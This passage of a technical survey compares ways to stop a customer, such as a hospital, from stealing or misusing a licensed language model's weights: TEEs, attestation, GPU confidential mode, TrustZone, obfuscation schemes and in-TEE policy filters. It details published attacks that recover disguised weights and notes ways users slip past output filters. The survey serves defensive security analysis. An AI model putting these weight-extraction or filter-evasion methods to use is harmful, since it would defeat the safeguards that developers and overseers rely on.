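NVIDIA's threat model has other exclusions that are harder to address through configuration, including vulnerable inference code, side channels (clues such as timing that leak secrets indirectly), physical attack and denial of service. Excluding physical attack is a problem for a developer whose model runs in someone else's server room. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* also makes the developer responsible for hardening the image, so a company with excellent machine-learning engineers but mediocre security engineers may leave it vulnerable.

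### Conditions on the key

The developer may want to take the key back after releasing it to the virtual machine. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) recommends treating the release of a key as a renewable lease. The machine has to keep presenting fresh evidence, and the lease ends when the evidence no longer matches the approved state. If researchers found a serious flaw in a firmware version, for example, the developer could remove that version from its approved list, and the hospital would have to update before renewing the lease.

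SecNeuron has no equivalent to the lease. But a lease works only if the approved software in the TEE erases the weights when the lease expires. It also makes the hospital dependent on a network connection. Microsoft notes that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation and must enforce the rules locally. A developer could grant a month-long lease so that the hospital can keep using the model during an outage, but a machine compromised on the second day might then keep running the model for another four weeks.

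Microsoft also separates attestation, which covers the machine and its software, from provenance, which shows where the model and its accompanying files came from and how they were built. It requires both before release because an approved virtual machine can load a tampered model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine. For the hospital, provenance would also address the tampering problem that SecNeuron's encryption does not solve.

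Microsoft's guidance states that confidential computing does not constrain what a manipulated model does through the interfaces it is allowed to use. For anything the measurements do not cover, the guidance relies on physical security, such as locked rooms, which in this case the hospital manages. Microsoft writes largely for customers who want to protect the model and their own data. A developer that distrusts the customer can use the same technology, but must itself decide whether to release the key.

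In the same month, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for recording the conditions a machine must meet to receive a model's key. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the developer signs off on these conditions, and the exchange with the key broker follows much the same steps as NVIDIA's. The evidence ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key. The broker encrypts the model's key so that it can be opened only in that launch.

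The transport key prevents the hospital from using a genuine TEE to produce a valid report and then collecting the model's key on an ordinary computer. The ordinary computer would receive a message it could not decrypt.

According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much less convincing as evidence about hardware because it runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. A developer would have to test the hardware-backed exchange on the machines it plans to approve.

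The standard also provides no way to distinguish a valid signature made by an intact chip from one made by somebody who has extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and points to published research on physical attacks. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, says that the standard "protects the model from the customer", which is the situation in the hospital case, and the customer has the best opportunity to attack the chip.

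### What GPU confidential computing encrypts

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, distinguishes two designs. In one, the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) has its own confidential mode. In the other, a TEE on the processor acts as a bridge to the accelerator. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had their own confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, have one too.

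A GPU normally copies data directly from the computer's main memory, but in confidential mode it cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the data and places it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted. If a model is spread over several Blackwell GPUs, the chips encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between them.

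Accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that they are. Yin and Wang (2026) write in *The Serialized Bridge* that the GPU uses a firewall to block outside access to a protected region of memory but does not encrypt the data in it. This second account seems better supported because it draws on a study of the architecture by Gu and colleagues. Either arrangement should stop the hospital's operating system from reading the weights, so the difference matters more to someone with physical access to the memory chips.

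Gu and colleagues also explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that such basic questions are hard to settle because most components of the confidential mode are closed, either built into the GPU or available only as compiled programs. They found that the contents of messages from the driver to the GPU's internal controller are encrypted, but the queue information, such as the pointers that track the messages, is not. Their conference slides still call the technology "a major step forward", but a developer that relies on it has to accept that few people outside NVIDIA can examine it fully.

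Attestation has a further gap when a model needs several GPUs. On a B300 server, the host runs the program that controls the switches between the GPUs, so the hospital would run it on its own server. Yin and Wang found that the attestation evidence does not yet identify this program or show how it has set up the connections. NVLink encryption should limit what a dishonest host could learn, but Asad and Grunseid measured its speed without testing its security.

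### What it costs on a server

Asad and Grunseid ran models on the same eight-GPU B200 server with confidential mode on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential-computing services and so benefits from showing a small slowdown, though they also report the configurations that performed badly. NVIDIA, which also has an interest in the result, advertises 98% of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which also sells confidential-computing services.

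Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) made a more independent measurement in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work at Anonym, Mozilla's advertising-technology subsidiary, and rented an H100 server from Google Cloud. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also tested the H100, as well as Intel processors without a GPU.

| Measured by | GPU | Set-up | Throughput lost |
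|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | range of batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Mistral-7B, fixed request rate | 15% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, fixed request rate | 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | several serving workloads | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | one GPU, SGLang software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | one GPU, patched software | about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
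| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | four or eight GPUs, patched software | about 1.5–3% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith give 17.7% and 21.1% for the two H100 results because they divide the difference by the confidential speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, as the other studies appear to do. Users would also wait 22% longer for an answer to start with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger. The test used a server with Secure Boot switched off, which a careful developer would probably not approve.

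The range is wide because the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, and some software communicates far more than it needs to. Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. When Yin and Wang timed a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, it took only 0.1% longer in confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid traced part of the delay to kernel submissions, the instructions that start each small piece of the calculation on the GPU. A submission took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In their test of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, producing one new token for each of eight users required about 185 submissions. The extra 12 microseconds per submission added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording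 the whole sequence and submitting it as a single unit.

The other large delay comes from copying each token back to the processor. Serving software normally starts the GPU on its next step while this copy is still under way, but in confidential mode the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, which, together with the recorded sequences, removed nearly all of the single-GPU penalty. Yin and Wang independently found the same cause. In one of their tests, changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed, and a separate thread recovered up to 92%, although they ran most of their B300 tests only once before they had to return the machine.

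The developer builds the image, so it chooses this software rather than the hospital. By including the patches, the developer can spare all its customers the 30–40% loss. It cannot remove the loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is greatest for short answers. With eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048. A hospital that mostly wants one-paragraph replies should expect a loss closer to 14%.

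Training in confidential mode took 10–13% longer on eight GPUs, or 24% longer in a lower-precision number format. This slowdown would matter if the developer let the hospital adapt the model to its own records inside the TEE without showing the hospital the weights. Start-up can also be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load gpt-oss-120b with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote for confidential mode.

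For an H100, Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a first estimate. That seems sensible for anyone who does not plan to patch the software and measure the loss, but it may be too little for a Blackwell GPU with stock software. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300, because a faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner but waits just as long for the encrypted link. An emerging standard called TDISP would let a GPU exchange data with the virtual machine directly, without bounce buffers, but it needs hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid did not yet have.

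A hospital without a suitable GPU could use the processor alone. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Intel's TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20% for Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Those figures compare a protected processor with an unprotected one, and a GPU would usually be much faster than either.

### A model sealed inside a phone

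A phone has much less memory than a server and no confidential virtual machines. But most phones have Arm TrustZone, which divides the chip into an ordinary side, where Android or another operating system runs, and a small secure side whose memory the ordinary side cannot read. Phone makers have mainly used TrustZone for small programs, and it is poorly suited to running a language model.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) nevertheless runs the whole of Llama-3-8B on a phone's secure side. The phone stores the encrypted weights and the model's key, which is itself encrypted under a key that the hardware protects. Only the secure side's operating system can decrypt the model's key, and it gives access only to the program that runs the model. The design relies on secure boot, which prevents the phone from starting secure-side software that the phone's maker has not approved,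 rather than on a check by the developer at each session.

Memory is the first difficulty. At one byte per weight, Llama-3-8B needs about 8 GB, and even high-end phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps. Loading the model only when somebody asks a question is slow. TrustZone can protect only contiguous memory, so the phone first has to move other apps' data out of the way, which can take 4.2 seconds. Reading the file, decrypting it and starting the software bring the total delay to 11.6 seconds before the model starts processing the question.

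Wang, Shi and colleagues address this with a method they call pipelined restoration. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the order in which it needs their weights is known in advance. While the phone computes the first layer, it can clear memory for the second, read its weights and decrypt them. If several jobs compete for the processor, the software does any computation that is ready, and otherwise prepares the weights it will need soonest.

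After an answer, the secure side releases memory gradually, starting with the last layers. The early layers stay in memory until other apps need the space, so processing of the next question can start at once while the rest of the model loads. This order also keeps the protected memory in one contiguous block.

The second difficulty is the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up AI calculations. Llama-3-8B needed 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with the processor alone, and the NPU made this step about 12 times faster. But ordinary apps also need the NPU for tasks such as improving photos. Giving the secure side its own complete driver would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code to the part of the phone that has to be trusted, and each handover would take 32 milliseconds. Some earlier designs avoided the problem by leaving part of the model outside the TEE in disguised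 form, but this weakened the protection.

TZ-LLM splits the driver in two. The ordinary side keeps the large part that manages power and decides whose turn it is. The secure side gets about 1,000 lines that can start a job and collect the result. A handover works like this:

1. The secure side puts an empty placeholder job in the ordinary queue.
2. When the placeholder's turn comes, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU.
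3. The secure driver blocks the ordinary side's access to the NPU's controls and waits for any earlier job to finish.
4. It lets the NPU read the protected memory, checks that this is the job it expected next, and runs it.
5. It withdraws the NPU's access to that memory and hands the NPU back.

The order ensures that no ordinary job is still on the NPU when the weights become readable. The sequence check stops a compromised operating system from repeating or reordering secure jobs.

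Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage for each request, TZ-LLM took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly. These slowdowns are small, but the choice of baseline makes them look smaller. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, TZ-LLM took about 2.5 to 3.7 times as long to produce the first token in a test with short chat messages, and 8–21% longer in tests with longer prompts. Wang, Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to keep the model in memory because it takes up so much space, which is fair for a phone but less so for a device that does little besides run the model.

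These tests used an Orange Pi, a small circuit board with 16 GB of memory and a phone-like chip, to run models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, would benefit less, because TZ-LLM cannot predict which weights will be needed and loads them all.

The threat model assumes that the attacker controls the phone's ordinary operating system and all its apps. It also assumes that the Arm hardware, the NPU, the secure operating system and the program that runs the model can be trusted, so a developer would have to rely on the maker of every phone it supports. It excludes side channels, attacks on the ciphers, denial of service and physical attacks on memory. The attacker can still see how large each block of weights is and how long each NPU job takes, which may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.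 TrustZone is weaker against physical attacks than the server designs because it does not encrypt main memory, so someone who read the phone's memory chips while the model was loaded would find the weights in plaintext.

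## The case for using both

Wang, Du and colleagues, who built SecNeuron, call it "orthogonal" to trusted execution environments (TEEs) because the two methods solve different problems. They also say that keys alone are not enough to stop customers from pooling permissions that each of them legitimately holds. To prevent this, they advise writing the restriction into the access policy or adding a TEE, rather than "relying solely on SECNEURON to implement logical isolation".

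Wang and colleagues' combined design would keep both the hospital's keys and the partly decrypted model inside the TEE. They expect this to prevent the hospital from stealing the decrypted weights or assembling the complete model through a series of authorisations. They also expect the partly decrypted model to fit into a TEE more easily than the full one. They did not build the design or measure these benefits.

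They also leave open how the keys would get into the TEE. In SecNeuron as built, the hospital receives its secret key directly and could keep a copy before passing it on. To prevent this, the developer would have to send the key from the start over an attested connection that ends inside the TEE, as in NVIDIA's design. A hospital that has ever held the key outside the TEE can go on decrypting its share of the published file on any computer.

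### How much memory a partly decrypted model saves

OPT-6.7B has roughly half a million MLP neurons with 8,192 weights each, which together make up about 4.3 billion of the model's 6.7 billion weights. Withholding one task prunes about 12% of these neurons, or 0.5 billion weights. At one byte per weight, this shrinks the model by 8%, from 6.4 GB to about 5.9 GB.

A hospital licensed only for diagnosis, one of five tasks, would save more. If withholding each of the other four removed a separate 12%, the saving would be about 2 GB, or a third of the model. The actual saving would probably be lower, because the neurons that diagnosis shares with other tasks have to stay.

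Neither saving makes much difference to whether the model fits. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists typical memory limits of 16 to 64 MB for Arm TrustZone and about 128 MB for the first version of Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program. A 5.9 GB model is about 46 times the larger limit. The confidential virtual machines on servers can have tens of gigabytes, so the full 6.4 GB would fit anyway. The saving would be most useful on a phone running something like TZ-LLM, which loads the whole model into TrustZone piece by piece, because a smaller model loads faster.

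### Sending disguised weights to an ordinary GPU

Many machines have a TEE on the processor but no way to extend it to the graphics chip. Running a language model entirely on the processor can be extremely slow. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a latency 112 times that of an unprotected model.

Partition schemes try to avoid this by splitting the work. The TEE keeps a few secrets and does the light operations, while the GPU does the large matrix multiplications using weights that the TEE or the developer has disguised. The TEE then recovers the correct result from the GPU's disguised output. This only helps if undoing the disguise takes much less work than the multiplication.

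The simplest disguise is a permutation, which puts the columns of a weight matrix in a secret order. Suppose a layer has the columns (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and the input is (2, 1). Multiplying the input by each column in turn gives the outputs 2, 7 and 4. If the GPU gets the columns in the order third, first, second, it returns 4, 2 and 7. The TEE holds the secret order, so it can rearrange the outputs as 2, 7 and 4 without doing any multiplication.

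The TEE can also scale the columns. If it multiplies the shuffled columns by 2, 3 and 0.5, the GPU receives (0, 8), (3, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) and returns 8, 6 and 3.5. The TEE divides these by 2, 3 and 0.5 to get 4, 2 and 7, then restores the order. The TEE does one division per output, whereas in a real layer the GPU does thousands of multiplications per output.

Zhou, Li and colleagues found that seven published schemes use only four operations between them, as they explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026):

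| Operation | What the TEE does to get the right answer | What an observer can still see | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the columns (Π) | puts the outputs back in order | every column, in the wrong place | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |
| Scale the columns (D) | divides each output by a secret number | the direction of every column | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| Change a few scattered weights (S) | subtracts the effect of those weights | nearly all the weights | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
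| Add a low-rank mask (L) | subtracts the effect of a few secret columns | everything outside a few directions | LoRO, ArrowCloak |

A low-rank mask adds something to every column, but everything it adds is a mixture of the same few secret columns. This keeps it cheap to undo. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four operations, in any order and however often repeated, can be written as

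disguised W = (W + S + L) D Π

So a designer who has only these four operations gains nothing by combining them in more elaborate ways, because anyone who can break this one formula in general can break every such combination.

### Breaks and repairs, 2025–2026

Shuffling and scaling have a weakness. In the small example, the disguised column (1.5, 0.5) is half as long as the original (3, 1) but points in the same direction.

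*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this, called ArrowMatch. It assumes that the developer fine-tuned its private model from a public one, and that the attacker can identify and download that public model. The attacker can also query the private model to label a small amount of data, less than 1% of the training set. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction of most columns. For example, a private column of (3, 1) might have started out as (3.1, 0.9) in the public model. In a real model, columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, so two unrelated columns almost never point the same way by chance.

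On models from the BERT, GPT-2 and ViT families (small by current standards), the ArrowMatch attack recovered private weights with over 98% accuracy. The stolen copies did 1.67 times as well as copies made by querying alone. With undisguised weights the ratio was 1.70, so the five disguising schemes tested gave almost no protection.

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak to fix this. It adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column before shuffling. In the example, the secret column could be the sum of the other three, (4, 5). Adding twice that to the first column gives (9, 10), which points in a quite different direction from (1, 0). The GPU returns 28 for it. The TEE multiplies the input by the secret column to get 13, then subtracts twice that from 28 to get the correct answer, 2. It needs to calculate the 13 only once for the whole layer.

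Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack did little better than an attacker who can only send queries. On a machine with Intel SGX, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that recovering the weights would require solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and have used as the basis for several modern ciphers.

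The paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025, and the defence lasted a year. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found faults in both the argument and the scheme. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors is to solve requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to look like that problem. Their conversion to whole numbers also left a stray scaling factor on one side of the equation.

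ArrowCloak itself fails because it adds multiples of the same column to every column of a matrix. Each column looks unrelated to its original, but the whole matrix has a strong common pattern, which an attacker can identify and remove. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the disguised weights and the exact public model from which the developer started. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, needs no queries or training data. It recovered 99.92–100% of the hidden column order in six models. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94–99.5% of inputs. For BERT-base, the attack took under 12 seconds.

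An obvious response is to use more secret columns. Liu and colleagues tried this with a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative:

| Secret columns in the mask | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | TEE's extra arithmetic, compared with doing all the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
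| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With only two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than chance, so 512 secret columns do protect the model. But with that many secret columns, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. These figures are operation counts, not timings, but better software seems unlikely to make this approach worthwhile.

### Noise that repeats

An attack from February 2026 targets the values that pass between the TEE and the GPU, and it does not need a public model. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE adds random noise to these values before shuffling them, to keep the GPU's owner from working out the secret order by watching. After the GPU does the multiplication, the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise.

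To calculate the noise's effect, however, the TEE has to multiply the noise by the weights, which is the kind of work it was meant to offload. Saini and colleagues found that using fresh noise every time with LLaMA-3 8B made a user wait 187 seconds for the first token of an answer. Designers can cut this to 3.6 seconds by computing a small set of noise vectors and their effects in advance, then mixing them in new random proportions for each use.

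Noise mixed from ten vectors can vary in only ten independent directions, however random the proportions are, while the values it is supposed to hide have 14,336 entries. Once an attacker has seen enough samples to identify those ten directions, the noise hides nothing in the others. SecNeuron's counters, as printed, have a related fault, because both designs reuse secret material that is only safe to use once. A larger set of vectors would help somewhat, but a TEE with 128 MB has room for at most about 56 per layer.

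Saini and colleagues took about six minutes to recover the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer, which are enough to unlock its weights. They found that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. They assumed that the TEE works perfectly, but that the attacker controls everything around it, knows the scheme and can choose the values to be masked. Their experiments used simulations of the protocols.

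The same flaw affects a check on the GPU's calculations. Soter and TSQP insert test inputs with known answers among the real inputs so that the TEE can detect tampering. These test inputs are also mixtures of a small prepared set, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and alter the results for everything else.

### The general attack

Xiong and colleagues found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and designed LoRO to fix it by covering all the weights with a low-rank mask. A model protected with LoRO took only 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack that works against LoRO, TSQP and ArrowCloak because it targets the general formula they share.

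Collapse also assumes a public starting model and a little labelled data, again no more than 1% of the training set. In its general form, it needs at least four differently disguised copies of the same weights. Several schemes supply these copies in normal operation because they change the disguise every few rounds. The changes are meant to stop attackers from accumulating observations, but each one gives the attacker another copy to use.

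Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the stolen model came within five percentage points of the original's accuracy, even if it did not recover every weight. They report that their Collapse attack extracted close copies of models protected by earlier defences, in tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They then added two new operations that mix the columns and disturb the rows. With these in place, the stolen copies were on average no better than what an attacker could get from queries alone. However, they tested this defence only against the unmodified attack, and they say they do not claim it is secure in general.

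ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all compare the disguised weights with public ones, so a frontier developer that trains its models from scratch and never publishes the starting point could fairly object that they don't apply to it. It would still be exposed to the attack on repeated noise. The objection also isn't available to the many companies that build medical or legal models by fine-tuning an open-weight one.

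### Newer designs

Several recent designs mix the weights more thoroughly. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, disguise each layer's matrix W as

disguised W = A⁻¹ W B

where A and B are secret random matrices. Every disguised weight is now a blend of many original ones. The next layer's disguise starts with B⁻¹, which cancels the B, so the values can flow from layer to layer without returning to the TEE. The TEE only has to disguise the input at the beginning and recover the answer at the end. Other schemes cross between the TEE and the GPU at every layer.

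In tests on models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but was eight or nine times faster than running everything in the TEE. Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the disguised model leaks no information about the original weights.

This claim seems too strong for the attention layers, at least as the equations appear in print. Two of the disguised matrices there are N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹ON, where V and O are the original weights and N and S are secret. Multiplying them cancels S and leaves N⁻¹(VO)N, which has the same eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) as VO. The eigenvalues are far from enough to recover the weights, but somebody with a list of candidate public models could use them to tell which one the developer started from. As with ArrowCloak, combining the matrices reveals more than any one of them does alone.

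*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for language models. It mixes the columns in blocks, combines this with a series of permutations, and lets the disguised values pass through several layers before the TEE is needed. The paper reports speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier disguises. *MirageNet* (2026) also keeps the keys in the user's TEE, and aims to leave someone who sees everything on the GPU no better off than someone who can only send queries.

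Other designs leave part of the model undisguised and protect only what a thief would find hardest to replace. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that protecting only the last layer of a language model is a mistake, because an attacker can train a substitute for it from the model's answers. Protecting the same number of layers at the beginning worked better and left customers about as free to adapt the model. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the most theft-sensitive fine-tuned add-ons in the TEE and puts the others on the GPU. These designs suit a developer mainly worried about competitors copying its product. They are less suited to withholding a capability, because the customer can study and retrain most of the model.

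For the hospital's developer, none of the partition schemes yet looks like a replacement for a GPU with its own confidential mode, but they show one reason to combine a TEE with neuron-level encryption. If the developer sends only the authorised neurons to be disguised, anyone who breaks the disguise can copy the diagnosis model but not the coding neurons.

### A chip that needs a key

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the secret key in the accelerator. The developer can publish the weights, but the model gives correct answers only on a chip that holds the right key. The rest of the model runs at full speed on that chip, without encrypted memory or a separate secure area for the weights.

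The developer picks one layer of MLP neurons, divides some of them into groups of 16, and rearranges the weights that follow to match a secret order of the neurons' outputs within each group. A small switching circuit on the chip puts the outputs into that order before they reach those weights. With the wrong key, or on an ordinary chip, the outputs arrive in the wrong order.

Scrambling neurons at random would do little damage, because large models tolerate a lot of disturbance. LLA therefore locks the neurons that produce outliers, the few unusually large values on which a model depends heavily. An attacker could find those few neurons and ignore the rest, so Li, Zhao and colleagues blend the outputs of the locked neurons before the scrambling, which makes every bit of the key matter about equally.

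In tests of LLA on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrong keys made all of the models unusable. A key of 7,168 bits, enough for 2,048 neurons, added less than 0.1% to the computation. The strongest attack tried to work out the key by comparing the locked model's answers with those of a working one. In two hours, it put at most 86% of 256 neurons back in their places, and at most 38% of 8,192. Two hours is a short time for somebody trying to steal a model that cost millions to train, so these figures are more useful for comparing settings than for estimating how long a lock would last.

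Li and colleagues assume that nobody can read the key out of the chip. They also acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked layer. The hospital would be in a good position to try, because it would have all the other weights and a working copy to imitate. A chip maker would also have to build the switching circuit into its products before anyone could use the method.

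LLA also locks all of a model's abilities together, because the neurons it locks matter for all of them. A developer could perhaps lock just the coding neurons this way and give the key to only some chips, but Li and colleagues did not try this, and the lock might be much weaker without outliers to scramble.

### What the full combination adds, and its price

The most complete combination for the hospital would use SecNeuron's groups and keys, an attested virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode. The developer's key service would check the machine and then send it the keys for diagnosis and for the common neurons. Everything the hospital decrypted would stay inside the virtual machine and the GPU.

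Adding a TEE to the keys would stop the hospital from copying or retraining its neurons. Two customers who wanted to pool their neurons would first have to get them out of two TEEs. The developer could also make the keys expire and add a filter to the image for tasks that neurons cannot separate.

The combination improves on a TEE alone mainly when the TEE fails. Suppose somebody at the hospital finds a way to read the TEE's memory. If it held the full model, that person now has a model that can write code. With the combination, they have only the diagnosis neurons and the common ones, which SecNeuron alone would have given the hospital on the first day. The restriction on coding would then depend on how well the neurons separate and how hard it is to retrain what is missing.

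This works only if the coding keys never reach the hospital's machine. If the developer instead encrypted the whole model under one key and had the software in the TEE delete the coding neurons after decryption, the running model would be identical, but a break-in between decryption and deletion would expose everything. The encrypted coding neurons also remain on the hospital's disk, where the TEE doesn't protect them. The developer would still need to ensure that SecNeuron's counters never repeat.

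Using both methods loses some of the advantages of each. Unlike SecNeuron alone, the combination needs particular hardware and trust in the companies that make it. It also leaves the hospital with an incomplete model, which in SecNeuron's tests lowered accuracy on some authorised tasks by around four percentage points.

Using both may slow the model only slightly. When a model serves one user at a time, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so pruning 8% of them could make it up to 8% faster. That could offset the slowdown of a few per cent that confidential mode usually causes with well-patched software. Start-up would take longer, because the TEE would have to decrypt the neurons each time.

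For a hospital that already has confidential GPUs, the biggest drawback of adding neuron keys is likely to be less accurate diagnosis. The developer would have to measure the loss on its own model, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to give up four points of accuracy to better protect the developer against a break-in that may never happen.

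## Whether a trusted execution environment can permit one task and refuse another

The developer chooses the software that runs in a TEE and can include policy code that decides what each user gets. Wang and colleagues write in the SecNeuron paper that TEEs "cannot prevent abuses", and they are right about a TEE that holds only a model and the software to run it.

Wang and colleagues describe filters as a potentially efficient way to tailor a model to different customers, but reject them because the machine's owner can bypass or remove them. If the filter ran inside a TEE, attestation would expose its removal, and the developer would withhold the weights. Whether the TEE can prevent abuse then depends on how good the policy code is.

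### Proving that the policy code is running

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) also hold that running a model inside a TEE is not enough, so they add controls on what the model can do. KNOX lets regulators test AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. For each request, it lists the tools and system calls the agent may use and the regulations that apply. A monitor inside the TEE checks every tool call against this list and blocks any that do not match. The prototype ran on an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100, and attestation added less than 1% to the running time.

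A similar monitor could let the hospital's model look up a drug interaction and stop it from running a shell command. But KNOX checks tool calls, so a program the model wrote in its answer would need a separate check.

Attestation shows which policy code is running, but not whether the code is any good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* makes this point about TEEs for companies that relay requests to language models: attestation proves "code identity, not benignity" (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). The code's fingerprint is useful only if it matches source code that someone has audited and that others can rebuild exactly. The developer wrote the policy code and knows what its fingerprint stands for, so the audit is mainly for the hospital.

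The developer may also want evidence about individual answers. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) puts hashes of the question, the model and the answer into one signed report, along with the GPU's attestation. For a conversation, the report also covers the earlier exchanges. A developer could add a hash of the user's permissions and later confirm that an answer came from a properly restricted model. Common operations took less than 11% longer than in a TEE without these measurements.

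If everyone at the hospital has the same permissions, the developer can fix them in the software image or in a signed settings file. If a researcher may use coding and a ward doctor may not, the policy code has to check each user's credentials itself, because a login server run by the hospital could approve anybody. A settings file also needs an expiry date or a version check. Otherwise the hospital could give the TEE an older file that grants more permissions and still has a valid signature.

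### Withholding an answer or removing an ability

Policy code can restrict a model in several ways, and only some of them affect what the running model is able to do.

| What the policy code does | The coding ability in the running model | What a user gets by evading the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Filters prompts and answers | Intact, with its output withheld | Code of full quality |
| Attaches adapters that make the model refuse | Intact, with its output withheld | Code of full quality |
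| Scrambles the model's last internal values unless the user has a key | Intact, with its output withheld | Code of full quality |
| Leaves out an adapter or module that contains the ability | Largely absent | Whatever the rest of the model learned |
| Lowers settings inside the network | Partly removed | Whatever ability remains |

A filter is the easiest to add. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran one inside an Amazon TEE to reassure users who doubted a developer's safety claims. Each answer came with a signed report showing that the filter had run. When they changed a line of the filter's code, a byte of the report or the answer itself, verification failed every time. Answers and filter checks took 25–38% longer than without the TEE, but the language models ran elsewhere, so this figure is a poor guide to the delay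 at a hospital that runs everything on its own GPU.

The filter's accuracy was a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues used the safety model Llama Guard 3, which caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. They warn developers not to present proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. Telling code from medical advice should be easier than judging whether a conversation is toxic, though users could make it harder by asking for a program written as a numbered list in plain English. Unlike any method that removes neurons, a filter can try to block ransomware while allowing ordinary programs.

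*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) trains an adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, for each feature that a company wants to sell, such as maths or database queries. Each adapter makes the model refuse its feature, and the software attaches the adapters for every feature a customer has not paid for. When several were attached at once, the model began to answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". *Locket* fixed this by limiting the combined adapter to the strength of the strongest single one. The model then refused every request for a locked feature and lost at most 7% of its performance on unlocked ones. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time or less.

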